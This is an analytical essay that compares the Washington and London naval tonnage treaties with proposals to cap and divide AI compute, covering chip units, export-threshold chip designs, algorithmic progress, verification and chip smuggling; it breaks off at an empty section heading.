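# Naval tonnage ratios and AI compute quotas: where the comparison fails and where it holds

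## The interwar tonnage ratios and the idea of dividing capped compute

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to limit their navies. It capped the total weight of each party's capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the largest and most heavily gunned warships of the time. The caps for the three largest navies were in the ratio 5:5:3, which became the treaty's best-known feature. Two treaties negotiated in London in 1930 and 1936 extended and amended the system. It remains the most familiar case of rival states dividing a capped military resource.

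Some researchers now propose limits on compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. If governments ever cap the total, they will have to decide who gets how much. The naval ratios are an obvious model, but their usefulness depends on how closely computer chips resemble battleships in the respects that mattered for the ratios.

### What the 1922 treaty divided

The treaty limits each party's total tonnage of capital ships and, separately, of aircraft carriers. It measures tonnage by standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship fully equipped for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, reproduces the treaty in full.

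| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Proportion (United States = 5) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Total | 1,715,000 | | 471,000 |

The 3 in 5:5:3 comes from Japan's capital ship limit of 315,000 tons, which was 0.6 of America's 525,000. France and Italy each had a third of the American limit. Japan's carrier limit was also 0.6 of America's, but France and Italy each had 0.44, so even in 1922 the ratios varied by ship type.

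A ratio is a proportion between parties, while a quota is the absolute amount one party may hold. The treaty set quotas, and the ratio follows from them. It also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Divided by the tonnage limit, the quotas would allow fleets of 15, 15, 9, 5 and 5 full-sized battleships.

The quotas applied to replacement tonnage, the total that each power could build up to as its old ships retired, and the fleets that the powers kept in 1922 did not match 5:5:3 exactly. The British Empire kept 22 ships totaling 580,450 tons and the United States kept 18 totaling 500,650 tons, so the British fleet began about 16 percent heavier even though the two quotas were equal. Planned completions and scrappings would narrow the gap to about 6 percent. France also started well above its quota. The fleets approached 5:5:3 slowly because a capital ship normally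 had to be twenty years old before it could be replaced, and the treaty barred most new construction for ten years.

The main dates run as follows:

- **1922–1923:** The five powers sign the treaty in February 1922, and it takes effect on 17 August 1923.
- **1927:** A conference in Geneva fails to extend the limits to cruisers and other smaller warships, for which the 1922 treaty had set a maximum size per ship but no totals.
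- **1930:** The United States, Britain and Japan agree on limits for those ships in London.
- **1934:** Japan gives the two years' notice that the 1922 treaty requires of a party that wants to end it.
- **1936:** On 15 January, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts, Japan's delegates walk out of the second London conference. The treaty that emerges without them has little effect, and the 1922 treaty expires on 31 December.

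### Compute as a stock and as a flow

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that large AI models need, mostly vast numbers of multiplications and additions. Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training builds or improves a model by passing data through it and adjusting its internal values to make its output better. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

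A training run for a leading model ties up thousands of chips for weeks, while a single use of the trained model needs far less compute, according to Lamberth and Scharre in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded in 2023 that control over chips would be most effective at the training stage. That conclusion is weaker now, because developers serve vast numbers of users and leave models working for hours at a time. Total inference compute is therefore large, even though one answer still takes little compute compared with a training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes a disagreement over whether a limit should count only the initial training or also later improvements and inference.

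Compute can mean a stock or a flow. The stock is the number of chips that someone holds. Because chips differ in power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used AI chip from 2022) with the same processing power. A chip twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two. The flow is the number of operations that the chips perform. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. The two are connected by a simple product:

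total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Suppose a developer achieves half that speed and wants to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs in 2025. The run would take 10 million seconds, or 116 days, on 100,000 H100s and nearly 2,000 years on 16. A limit on the stock of chips therefore also limits the flow of computation, provided the limit is tight enough and time is short.

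The 1922 treaty capped a stock of ships but did not limit how far or how often they sailed. The nearest equivalent for AI is a count of chips, and rough counts exist. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. That is a ratio of 5:1.6, which put China close to where France and Italy each stood in 1922 and well below Japan. The gap in processing power was wider still because the American chips were better.

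### Three kinds of cap

Proposals to "cap compute" can mean quite different things, and most of them have little to do with ratios.

Proposals to cap compute usually set a uniform limit on the FLOP that anyone may use in a single training run. Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty of this type in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Despite its title, the treaty is a moratorium on development above a threshold and does not divide up a global total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also relies on FLOP thresholds. Under such rules, a country with a million chips and a country with a thousand face the same limit per run, although the first can carry out many more runs. The naval counterpart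 is the limit of 35,000 tons per ship, which applied to Italy and the United States alike.

A cap on total compute would limit the world's stock of chips, or the FLOP that all of them perform in a year, but it wouldn't determine who holds the chips. If the 1922 treaty had only capped the world's capital ships at 1,715,000 tons, every navy would have had a reason to build as fast as possible, before the others used up the allowance.

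Dividing that total would give each state or firm its own quota. Only this arrangement resembles the naval ratios, and the hard bargaining would be over the shares. Under a hypothetical cap of 10 million H100-equivalents divided between the United States and China, a 5:3 split would give the United States 6.25 million and China 3.75 million. A split in proportion to the CSIS chip counts would give them about 7.6 million and 2.4 million, a shift of about 1.3 million chips from China to the United States. A uniform limit on training runs doesn't require the parties to agree on a ratio, which may be one reason drafters prefer it.

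### The naval treaty in AI debates

Writers on AI agreements have already used the naval precedent in several ways. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats it as a precedent for numerical limits on technology that does not yet exist and for withdrawal terms. The annotated *Article IV* on the website If Anyone Builds It, a version of the training rules in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, cites the practice of listing ships to be scrapped by name. Lamberth and Scharre include the naval treaties among the attempts to control industrial-age weapons, which they consider a useful guide for military AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws the opposite lesson in its commentary *AI Dialogue with China*. It argues that the treaty left its faithful members constrained once Japan was free to build, so Washington should talk to Beijing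 about AI without signing an agreement.

Finke assumes a limit on the compute used to train an AI, and the naval limits he names, on displacement and gun diameter, include the rules for individual ships. That comparison is fair, but it draws no support from the 5:5:3 ratio, which applied to national totals. R Street's case rests partly on the claim that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since a model's parameter count (the number of its internal values) is a poor guide to what the model can do. This is right about parameters, but the objection doesn't apply to chips, which analysts do count. CSIS raises a better version of the objection. It favors compute as the main measure of the rivalry but warns that national totals miss the decisive factor, which is whether China can centralize enough of its compute. Two countries could comply exactly with a ratio and still differ greatly in what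 they could do with their shares.

As of early December 2026, no agreement between governments caps or divides compute. The United States and China have gone no further than talking. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the two countries would set up a regular exchange on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they planned to share testing methods and open a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these measures restrain neither country and include no verification, so they are not arms control.

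The two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November did not change this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Such export rules limit what another country can hold, but one government imposes them without the other's agreement.

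### When a naval lesson carries over

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and naval ones could easily do the same. A reasonable safeguard is to ask why the naval treaties turned out as they did, because a lesson from them transfers to compute only if chips share the feature of warships that produced the outcome. This applies to warnings as well as encouraging lessons. If Japan's departure did damage because of some property that chips lack, then R Street's warning fails along with the optimists' lesson.

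In 1922 the five powers listed by name every capital ship they meant to keep, 70 in all. They could do this because capital ships were few, huge and easy to tell apart. The CSIS projection for the United States and China alone comes to almost 19 million chips. A treaty could hardly list those one by one, though it might list the large data centers that house them.

Six features of warships need this kind of examination:

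- **Countable.** One unit, the ton of standard displacement, covered every capital ship.
- **Visible.** The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each power undertook to tell the others when it laid a keel, how large the ship would be and when it was complete, and a battleship is a difficult thing to hide.
- **Slow to build.** A power could normally start a replacement seventeen years after the old ship's completion and make the exchange after twenty, so the rules left about three years for construction.
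- **Hard to convert.** A merchant ship does not readily become a battleship. Even so, the treaty forbade peacetime preparations to arm merchant ships, apart from stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches.
- **State-owned.** The governments that signed also owned the fleets, and could scrap their own ships by giving an order.
- **Hard to transfer.** The treaty prohibited any gift or sale of a warship that would put it into a foreign navy, and other powers would soon notice a battleship under a new flag.

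Dividing compute would also require at least one government to accept a smaller share than others, as Japan, France and Italy did when they agreed to less tonnage than the two leading powers. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI development that would keep it permanently in second place.

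## Treaty cruisers and chips designed to a legal limit

Before five governments could divide battleship tonnage, they had to agree on how to measure a warship's weight. A warship weighs thousands of tons less when it returns to port with nearly empty tanks than when it left with full ones, and each navy had its own convention for stating the weight. The conference settled on standard displacement, and every quota in the naval treaties depends on that measure.

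The treaty's definition of displacement, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, describes a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", with all the ammunition, food and stores it would carry in war. The definition excludes fuel and reserve boiler water, so no ship ever went to sea in this condition.

The treaty left fuel out of a ship's tonnage because the Americans objected to counting it. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an account on a naval history site, explains that the obvious method was to weigh each ship with a fixed fraction of its fuel and stores, such as half or two-thirds. But American warships had to be able to cross the Pacific, while Italian ones could stay in the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, American designers would have to use part of their allowance for oil, while Italian designers could use the same tons for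 guns and armor. Leaving fuel out reduced the American disadvantage but didn't remove it, because large tanks need a larger hull, and the hull's steel still counted.

The negotiators knew that two ships of equal standard displacement could therefore differ in fighting power. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, notes that the opening American proposal gave Britain about 604,000 tons of capital ships and the United States about 501,000. The fleets would have been roughly equal in combat because the American ships were newer. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, would have preferred a ratio of ships to a ratio of tons. The treaty also let ships already in service keep their old national ratings, so the new unit applied in full only to ships not yet built.

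Navies soon found ways to exploit the definition itself. In the comments under the Naval Gazing article, its author mentions ships that kept their torpedo-protection compartments dry most of the time so that the liquid would not count. A reader adds that the US Navy relabeled half the ammunition storage in one class of cruisers as "emergency reserves". Both examples are only comments, but they fit the wording of the treaty, which counts what a ship is meant to carry in war and lets each navy decide what that is.

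### The cruiser race

The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no overall limit on cruisers. The individual limits were high enough to allow Britain's Hawkins class, which were large cruisers for their day, at nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, wanted to extend the battleship ratios to smaller warships. Beatty objected that Britain needed enough of them to protect its trade and colonies, however many its rivals had. Hall calls this the doctrine of "absolute requirements", and France took a similar view of its own empire. Naval Gazing puts the British requirement at 70 cruisers, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. A state with very many AI users could likewise argue that its need for inference chips depends on those users and has little to do with a rival's stock.

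Dropping the subject seemed to do little harm in 1922. According to Hall, most of the navies had more small warships left over from the war than they could easily man, and nobody was racing to build cruisers. The main exception was the United States, which had built no cruisers during the war and was short of modern ones.

Navies still raced to build cruisers under the treaty. A cruiser smaller than the limit risked meeting one built up to it, so the maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns became the standard design. Britain's Kent, America's Pensacola and Italy's Bolzano were all treaty cruisers of this kind. They suited Britain worst, since it needed many ships and had little money for large ones.

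President Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to close the gap. The three main powers were far apart, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019). The United States proposed applying the battleship ratios to cruisers, with a limit for itself of around 250,000 tons. Britain proposed splitting cruisers into a heavy type, the existing treaty cruiser, and a light type of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns. Japan cared less about ship types than about raising its share from 60 to 70 percent.

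Britain and America disagreed partly over what unit to use for the limit. The American limit would allow 25 cruisers of 10,000 tons or 33 of 7,500 tons, but Britain wanted 70 cruisers. Even at 7,500 tons each, these would total 525,000 tons, more than twice the American limit. A cap on total tonnage suited the United States because it wanted large ships that could fight in the Pacific, while Britain mostly wanted many ships. American shipbuilders also lobbied against a deal. The conference failed, and Hall describes the aftermath as the low point of Anglo-American relations in the period.

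The 1930 London conference succeeded by no longer treating all cruiser tons as alike. Its treaty, reprinted by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, set separate quotas for four categories of vessel. A gun caliber of 6.1 inches separated heavy cruisers from light ones.

| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japanese tonnage (United States = 1) |
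|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 12 ships, 108,400 tons | 0.60 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons | 0.70 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons | 0.70 |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 1.00 |

An ingenious clause let the United States give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. The odd number makes sense as a way to match Britain's total. If the United States made all three exchanges, it would have 15 heavy cruisers, the same number as Britain, and 338,998 tons of cruisers of both types, compared with Britain's 339,000. The clause in effect set an exchange rate of about one and a half tons of light cruiser to one ton of heavy cruiser, although the treaty measured both in the same tons.

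Designers then took advantage of what the new limits still allowed. A light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons, and the United States built its Brooklyn class to nearly that size with fifteen 6-inch guns. Japan armed its Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns but designed the ships to take 8-inch turrets, which it later installed. France and Italy refused to join this part of the treaty because, according to Naval Gazing, both were working on new types of ship between destroyer and cruiser.

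The drafters kept closing gaps. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship above 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward the quota. Japan began building one, the Ryujo, in 1929, and the 1930 treaty extended the definition to carriers of any size. The 1936 treaty cut the limit for new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns. It also banned capital ships below 17,500 tons, so that nobody could build an oversized cruiser and call it a battleship.

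### Chips built to an export threshold

The United States has restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing chips to the American thresholds, as navies had designed cruisers to the 10,000-ton treaty limit, although the export rules are not a treaty and Nvidia is a company, not a state.

The main measure in the rules is total processing performance, or TPP:

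TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers processed

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number. A chip handles short numbers faster than long ones but less precisely, and multiplying by the bit length makes the speeds roughly comparable. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same either way (15,824 and 15,832). The H20, a version for China, performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's.

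Nvidia's specifications for the server versions of five chips show what it changed each time:

| Chip | Market | TPP | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | General | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | China | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | General | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | China | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | China | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

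The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 and left the processing power unchanged, releasing the A800 about a month after the rule and the H800 later. Slower links slow training, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, but good engineering can recover part of the loss. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek likely trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that had entered China before the government updated the rules.

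That update came in October 2023. It dropped the test for links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to trigger the controls. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, with lower TPP thresholds for denser chips. The H20's TPP was 32 points below a threshold of 2,400, a margin of just over 1 percent. Its density of about 2.9 was also below the limit of 3.2 that applied to chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. By contrast, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, reports that an H100 exceeds the TPP threshold almost tenfold.

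The H20 matches the H100's full link speed and has faster memory. Nvidia had given up most of the processing power that the rule counted, but improved memory speed, which was not counted. As the Institute for Progress explains, processing power usually limits training, while memory speed usually limits inference. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training a large model, but it could compete with the much more powerful H100 on many inference tasks.

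In April 2025 the US government began to require a license for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or link speeds. By that December it had approved only limited quantities. AI Frontiers describes American policy in the Biden years as a fixed threshold that the government progressively lowered, and the government has since begun to cap sales volumes too. The naval powers took eight years to cap their cruiser fleets. The US government closed the link-speed loophole in one year and the H20 loophole eighteen months later, in both cases after Nvidia had sold chips that used it.

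This part of the naval experience applies to compute with little adjustment. Whatever legal limit separates controlled from uncontrolled chips, designers will build chips just below it and put their effort into whatever it does not measure. This requires no bad faith, since the A800 and the H20 were legal when Nvidia introduced them, just as most treaty cruisers were meant to be legal.

A limit on each unit is weaker for chips than it was for ships, though. Two 10,000-ton cruisers could not replace a 20,000-ton battleship, because neither could carry a battleship's guns or armor. Chips can be combined much more effectively. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) examined the B30A, a proposed chip for China with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at half the price. A buyer could get roughly the same capability for the same money by ordering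 twice as many. A cap on each chip's power, with no cap on the total, may therefore restrain a well-funded state much less than the cruiser limit restrained a navy.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of tonnage

Analysts can count chips, but this does not fully answer the R Street Institute's claim that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, because the chips could still lack a usable common unit.

Several groups already publish figures in such a unit. *AI chip production*, a database from the AI research group Epoch AI, lists chips both as units and as H100-equivalents, with an error range for each. It shows that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported the world total. The estimates rest on financial reports and analysts' figures because companies often don't disclose exact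 sales. A treaty that required declarations would provide better data.

Measuring one chip's capacity against another's is harder. Suppose a treaty allows two states one million chips each. State A fills its quota with H100s from 2022 and State B with B300s from 2025. A B300 performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and three times as many on 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot process directly.

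| Unit | State A | State B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million | 1 million | 1:1 |
| H100-equivalents, 8-bit numbers | 1 million | 2.5 million | 1:2.5 |
| Total TPP, at each chip's best score | 15.8 billion | 60 billion | 1:3.8 |
| Operations per second, at each chip's fastest | 2 × 10^21 | 15 × 10^21 | 1:7.6 |

Equal quotas of chips leave State B between 2.5 and 7.6 times ahead, depending on the measure. A training run that takes 116 days on 100,000 of State A's chips would take about 46 days on 100,000 of State B's at the same efficiency. State A could catch up within its quota by replacing old chips with new ones. The 1922 treaty also allowed ships to be replaced, but normally only after twenty years. The Institute for Progress found that recent chip generations have been used to train leading models for roughly four years, and Nvidia now releases a new generation about every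 year.

A count of chips is therefore a bad unit, worse than a count of battleships would have been. H100-equivalents are much better, but they leave the choice of number format open. The Institute for Progress estimated that, if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, American compute produced in 2026 would be 21 or 49 times Chinese compute, depending on whether the newer American chips ran on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

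The exchange rate between chips also depends on the task. Nvidia has advertised its newer Blackwell chips as 30 times better at inference than the H200, an upgraded H100. The Institute for Progress adjusted for price and for the favorable test conditions, and found Blackwell nearly equal to the H200 on many inference tasks, up to five times better on the tasks that suit it best, and about 1.5 times better in training. The institute's figures compare value for money, so they can't be used directly to convert one chip into another, but they show why two honest analysts could disagree about what a stock of older chips is worth.

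Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips used by Google, rose about 65 percent in one quarter by chip count and doubled by compute. On average, each chip provided about as much compute as 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that froze 8-bit capacity on the assumption that it tracked what agents could do would have missed much of the change.

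Even the current balance between the United States and China depends on the unit of measurement. The CSIS projection for the end of 2025 comes to about three American chips for every Chinese one. AI Frontiers weighted each country's stock by the effectiveness of its chips and put the American advantage at roughly 10 to 1. The two estimates also differ in date and method, so units don't explain all of the difference, but Chinese and American negotiators would have good reason to argue for different measures.

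None of this supports R Street's claim that no equivalent exists. Tonnage also failed to measure fighting power, and the signatories made it work by adding rules about guns, age and ship type, and eventually an explicit exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers. A compute treaty could likewise measure processing power in one stated number format, add limits on memory and link speed, and publish a conversion table for every chip on the market. Governments would argue over the table tediously and in their own interest, much as they did over cruisers, but a workable unit for a given year seems within reach.

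### How long a unit of compute keeps its meaning

A ton of battleship provided about as much fighting power in 1930 as in 1922, partly because the treaty limited improvements. It halted most new construction and let navies rebuild old ships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines. With a few exceptions, navies could not change the side armor or main guns. A cap on chips would not hold the capability of each chip steady in this way, because developers can keep improving the software that runs on them.

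Researchers measure this improvement, known as algorithmic progress, by how fast the training compute for a fixed level of capability falls. If a model needed 10^26 FLOP last year and an equally capable one needs a third of that today, progress was 3x in the year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates progress at 2x to 6x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found anything from 2x to 400x, with a median around 10x, but describes this method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x.

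The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of the overall estimates. It covers models that match a level other models have already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Catching up is also what a state with a small quota would most want to do.

Inference is improving as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms lower the price of reaching a given benchmark score by about 3x a year, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. A fixed stock of chips can therefore do more useful work each year even if its owner never trains another model.

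Any single number deserves distrust because developers often keep their training compute secret, popular tests become too easy within a few years, and some models do better on tests than in real use. The Epoch AI review also suggests that much of the measured progress comes from better training data. One way to get such data is distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capability of the model it learned from while using about 3 percent of the compute. If distillation works across borders, a stronger model trained by one party lowers the amount of compute another party needs. Naval quotas had no equivalent problem.

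Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues raise a more basic challenge in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations one by one from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Much of the remainder came from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying the result to leading models means extrapolating a long way.

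If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap that kept training runs from growing would also slow algorithmic progress, so the capability developers get from a given amount of compute would rise more slowly than recent trends suggest. But a cap would give every developer a stronger reason to look for ways to do more with the same compute. Nobody has tried such a cap, so it is hard to know which effect would be larger.

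Still, even algorithmic progress at the low end of the estimates would seriously weaken a compute quota. The 1922 treaty required a conference as soon as possible after its first eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". The table shows how eight years of steady algorithmic progress would affect a compute quota. The last column gives the lead in algorithms that would cancel a 5:3 advantage in compute.

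| Yearly progress | Total gain after 8 years | Lead that offsets a 5:3 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 256x | 8.8 months |
| 3x | 6,561x | 5.6 months |
| 6x | 1.7 million x | 3.4 months |
| 10x | 100 million x | 2.7 months |

These rates are unlikely to continue unchanged for eight years, and the bottom rows are there mainly to show how unreliable a long-range forecast is. But even at 3x a year, a fairly cautious figure, a run that needed 100,000 H100s for 116 days when the treaty took effect would need 16 of them for about 110 days at the first review. A quota meant to keep that capability in the hands of a few states would by then no longer do so, even if every party had stayed within it. To keep the drift below a factor of two, the parties would have to revise the quotas every seven or eight months.

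Algorithmic progress weakens the ratio less than it weakens the quotas. If all parties use the same algorithms, progress multiplies each party's effective compute by the same factor, and the ratio stays at 5:3. Published methods spread quickly, so parties may often have nearly the same algorithms. But the ratio shifts when one side keeps a discovery to itself. If algorithmic progress triples effective compute each year, the state with the smaller share draws level once its algorithms are about five and a half months ahead, and an inspector who counts chips would find no violation.

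## Overweight cruisers, smuggled chips and what rivals can see

The naval treaties had no inspectors. A naval attaché, the embassy officer who reports on the local fleet, could count hulls in a harbor. But the quotas were in tons, and nobody can tell what a ship weighs by looking at it, so each navy relied on tonnage figures that the others supplied. The usual explanation for the lack of inspectors, that warships are visible, is therefore only half right.

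The 1922 treaty, as printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, required each power to report when a new capital ship or aircraft carrier was authorized and when its keel was laid. The power also had to report the ship's standard displacement, length, beam (its width) and draft (the depth of the hull below the waterline), and to report the displacement and dimensions again on completion. The 1922 treaty required no such notice for cruisers, but the 1930 treaty did. The 1936 treaty went further. It required the powers to exchange building programs every year and to give technical details of each ship at least four months before laying its keel, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study by Richard Dean Burns and Donald Urquidi of arms agreements between the world wars. None of the three treaties allowed a power to board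 a rival's ship or visit the yard that built it.

The dimensions were useful because they let other navies check the declared weight. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton. With all lengths in feet:

displacement in tons = length × beam × draft × fullness ÷ 35

A hypothetical cruiser is 600 feet long and 65 feet wide, with a draft of 17 feet. Its fullness, the share of a box of those dimensions that the underwater hull fills, is 0.53, which is typical of a fast cruiser, so it displaces about 10,000 tons. If its builders secretly add 2,000 tons of armor, it floats about two and a half feet deeper. A photograph would show the length and width, but the extra draft might only mean that the ship had full fuel tanks, which the treaty didn't count. To be sure of the weight, an observer would have to know how much fuel was on board or get the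 ship into a dry dock.

### Two overweight cruisers

In 1936 an explosion of aviation fuel damaged the bow of the Italian cruiser Gorizia near Tangier, and the ship went into a British dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs. Italy had declared it at 10,000 tons, the legal maximum, but British dockyard staff measured the hull and found that the ship was over the limit. Naval reference works now usually give its standard displacement as about 11,700 tons, which is 17 percent too heavy. When the British measured it, Gorizia had been in service for nearly five years and the treaty had only months left to run.

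Japan's Mogami-class light cruisers raised suspicion sooner, because Japan declared them at 8,500 tons although each carried as many main guns as an American Brooklyn of nearly 10,000 tons. In an often-repeated story, a British warship designer who saw the figures concluded that the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying. Historians generally put the first ships at around 11,200 tons on completion, 32 percent above the declared weight and 12 percent above the limit for any cruiser. Some of the excess was unplanned, because the hulls proved weak and top-heavy and the repairs added weight.

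Overweight ships also distorted the ratio, which allowed Japan 0.70 of the American tonnage in light cruisers. Four Mogamis, each 2,700 tons over its declared weight, would have added 10,800 hidden tons and raised the real ratio to about 0.78 if both countries had otherwise built exactly to their quotas. Japan completed only two of the four before the treaties lapsed.

### The 1968 verdict on verification

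Burns and Urquidi found no sign that the negotiators of the naval treaties had considered a control agency. The signatories relied on good faith and, apparently, on their attachés, who rarely complained of having too little information. Across all the interwar agreements, Burns and Urquidi found no meaningful link between supervision and compliance. The Versailles treaty, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany, had the most elaborate inspections and far more violations than the naval treaties. Burns and Urquidi attribute the difference to states mostly keeping the terms they had negotiated and evading those forced on them.

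The study usefully challenges the idea that more inspection always produces more compliance, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. Inspectors find violations, so a count of known violations makes uninspected treaties look better observed than they were. The study concluded that the signatories appeared to have honored the naval treaties, which is hard to reconcile with the overweight Gorizia and Mogami-class cruisers. It also found no evidence that Germany had built battleships above the agreed size, although Bismarck, officially 35,000 tons, displaced about 41,000.

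The study is more convincing on the harm done by suspicion. The 1922 treaty barred Japan from fortifying its Pacific islands, but no foreign naval observers could visit them. American officers at first scorned any inspection system, then came to want one as rumors of secret bases spread. Japanese records later did not support the rumors, but by then the suspicion had helped persuade American officials that Japan was unlikely to honor any treaty. A lack of inspectors can therefore also hurt an honest state, because it cannot prove that it is complying.

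### Why a cruiser could not be 10,000 tons overweight

Naval Gazing accepts that Japan, Italy and Germany cheated extensively but argues that the treaties still limited how they could cheat. A "10,000-ton" cruiser might really weigh 12,000 tons, which was a substantial advantage, but it could not weigh 20,000 tons and carry 10-inch guns.

By the displacement formula, another 10,000 tons would push the imaginary cruiser nearly 13 feet deeper into the water. Its designers would have to make the hull longer and wider instead, and any attaché with a camera could see that. Consistent with this, the known excesses were smaller. Gorizia and Bismarck were both about 17 percent over their limits, and the Mogamis were about a third over their declared weight. Since rivals also knew how many large ships each navy had, they could roughly estimate the most tonnage it could be hiding.

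With chips, unlike cruisers, rivals know how powerful each unit is but not how many there are. Nvidia publishes the H100's performance and any buyer can test it, so nobody can secretly own H100s that are 17 percent more powerful than the published figure. But each hidden chip adds its full processing power to the owner's stock. A cruiser's hull limited how overweight the ship could be, whereas nothing about the declared chips limits the number of undeclared ones.

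Small shipments add up, though the known ones are very small. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. At $25,000 per H100, the average shipment would contain about 11 chips. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the traffic, because they cover only six months of records and only chips named in the documents.

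### What outsiders can see of a chip stock

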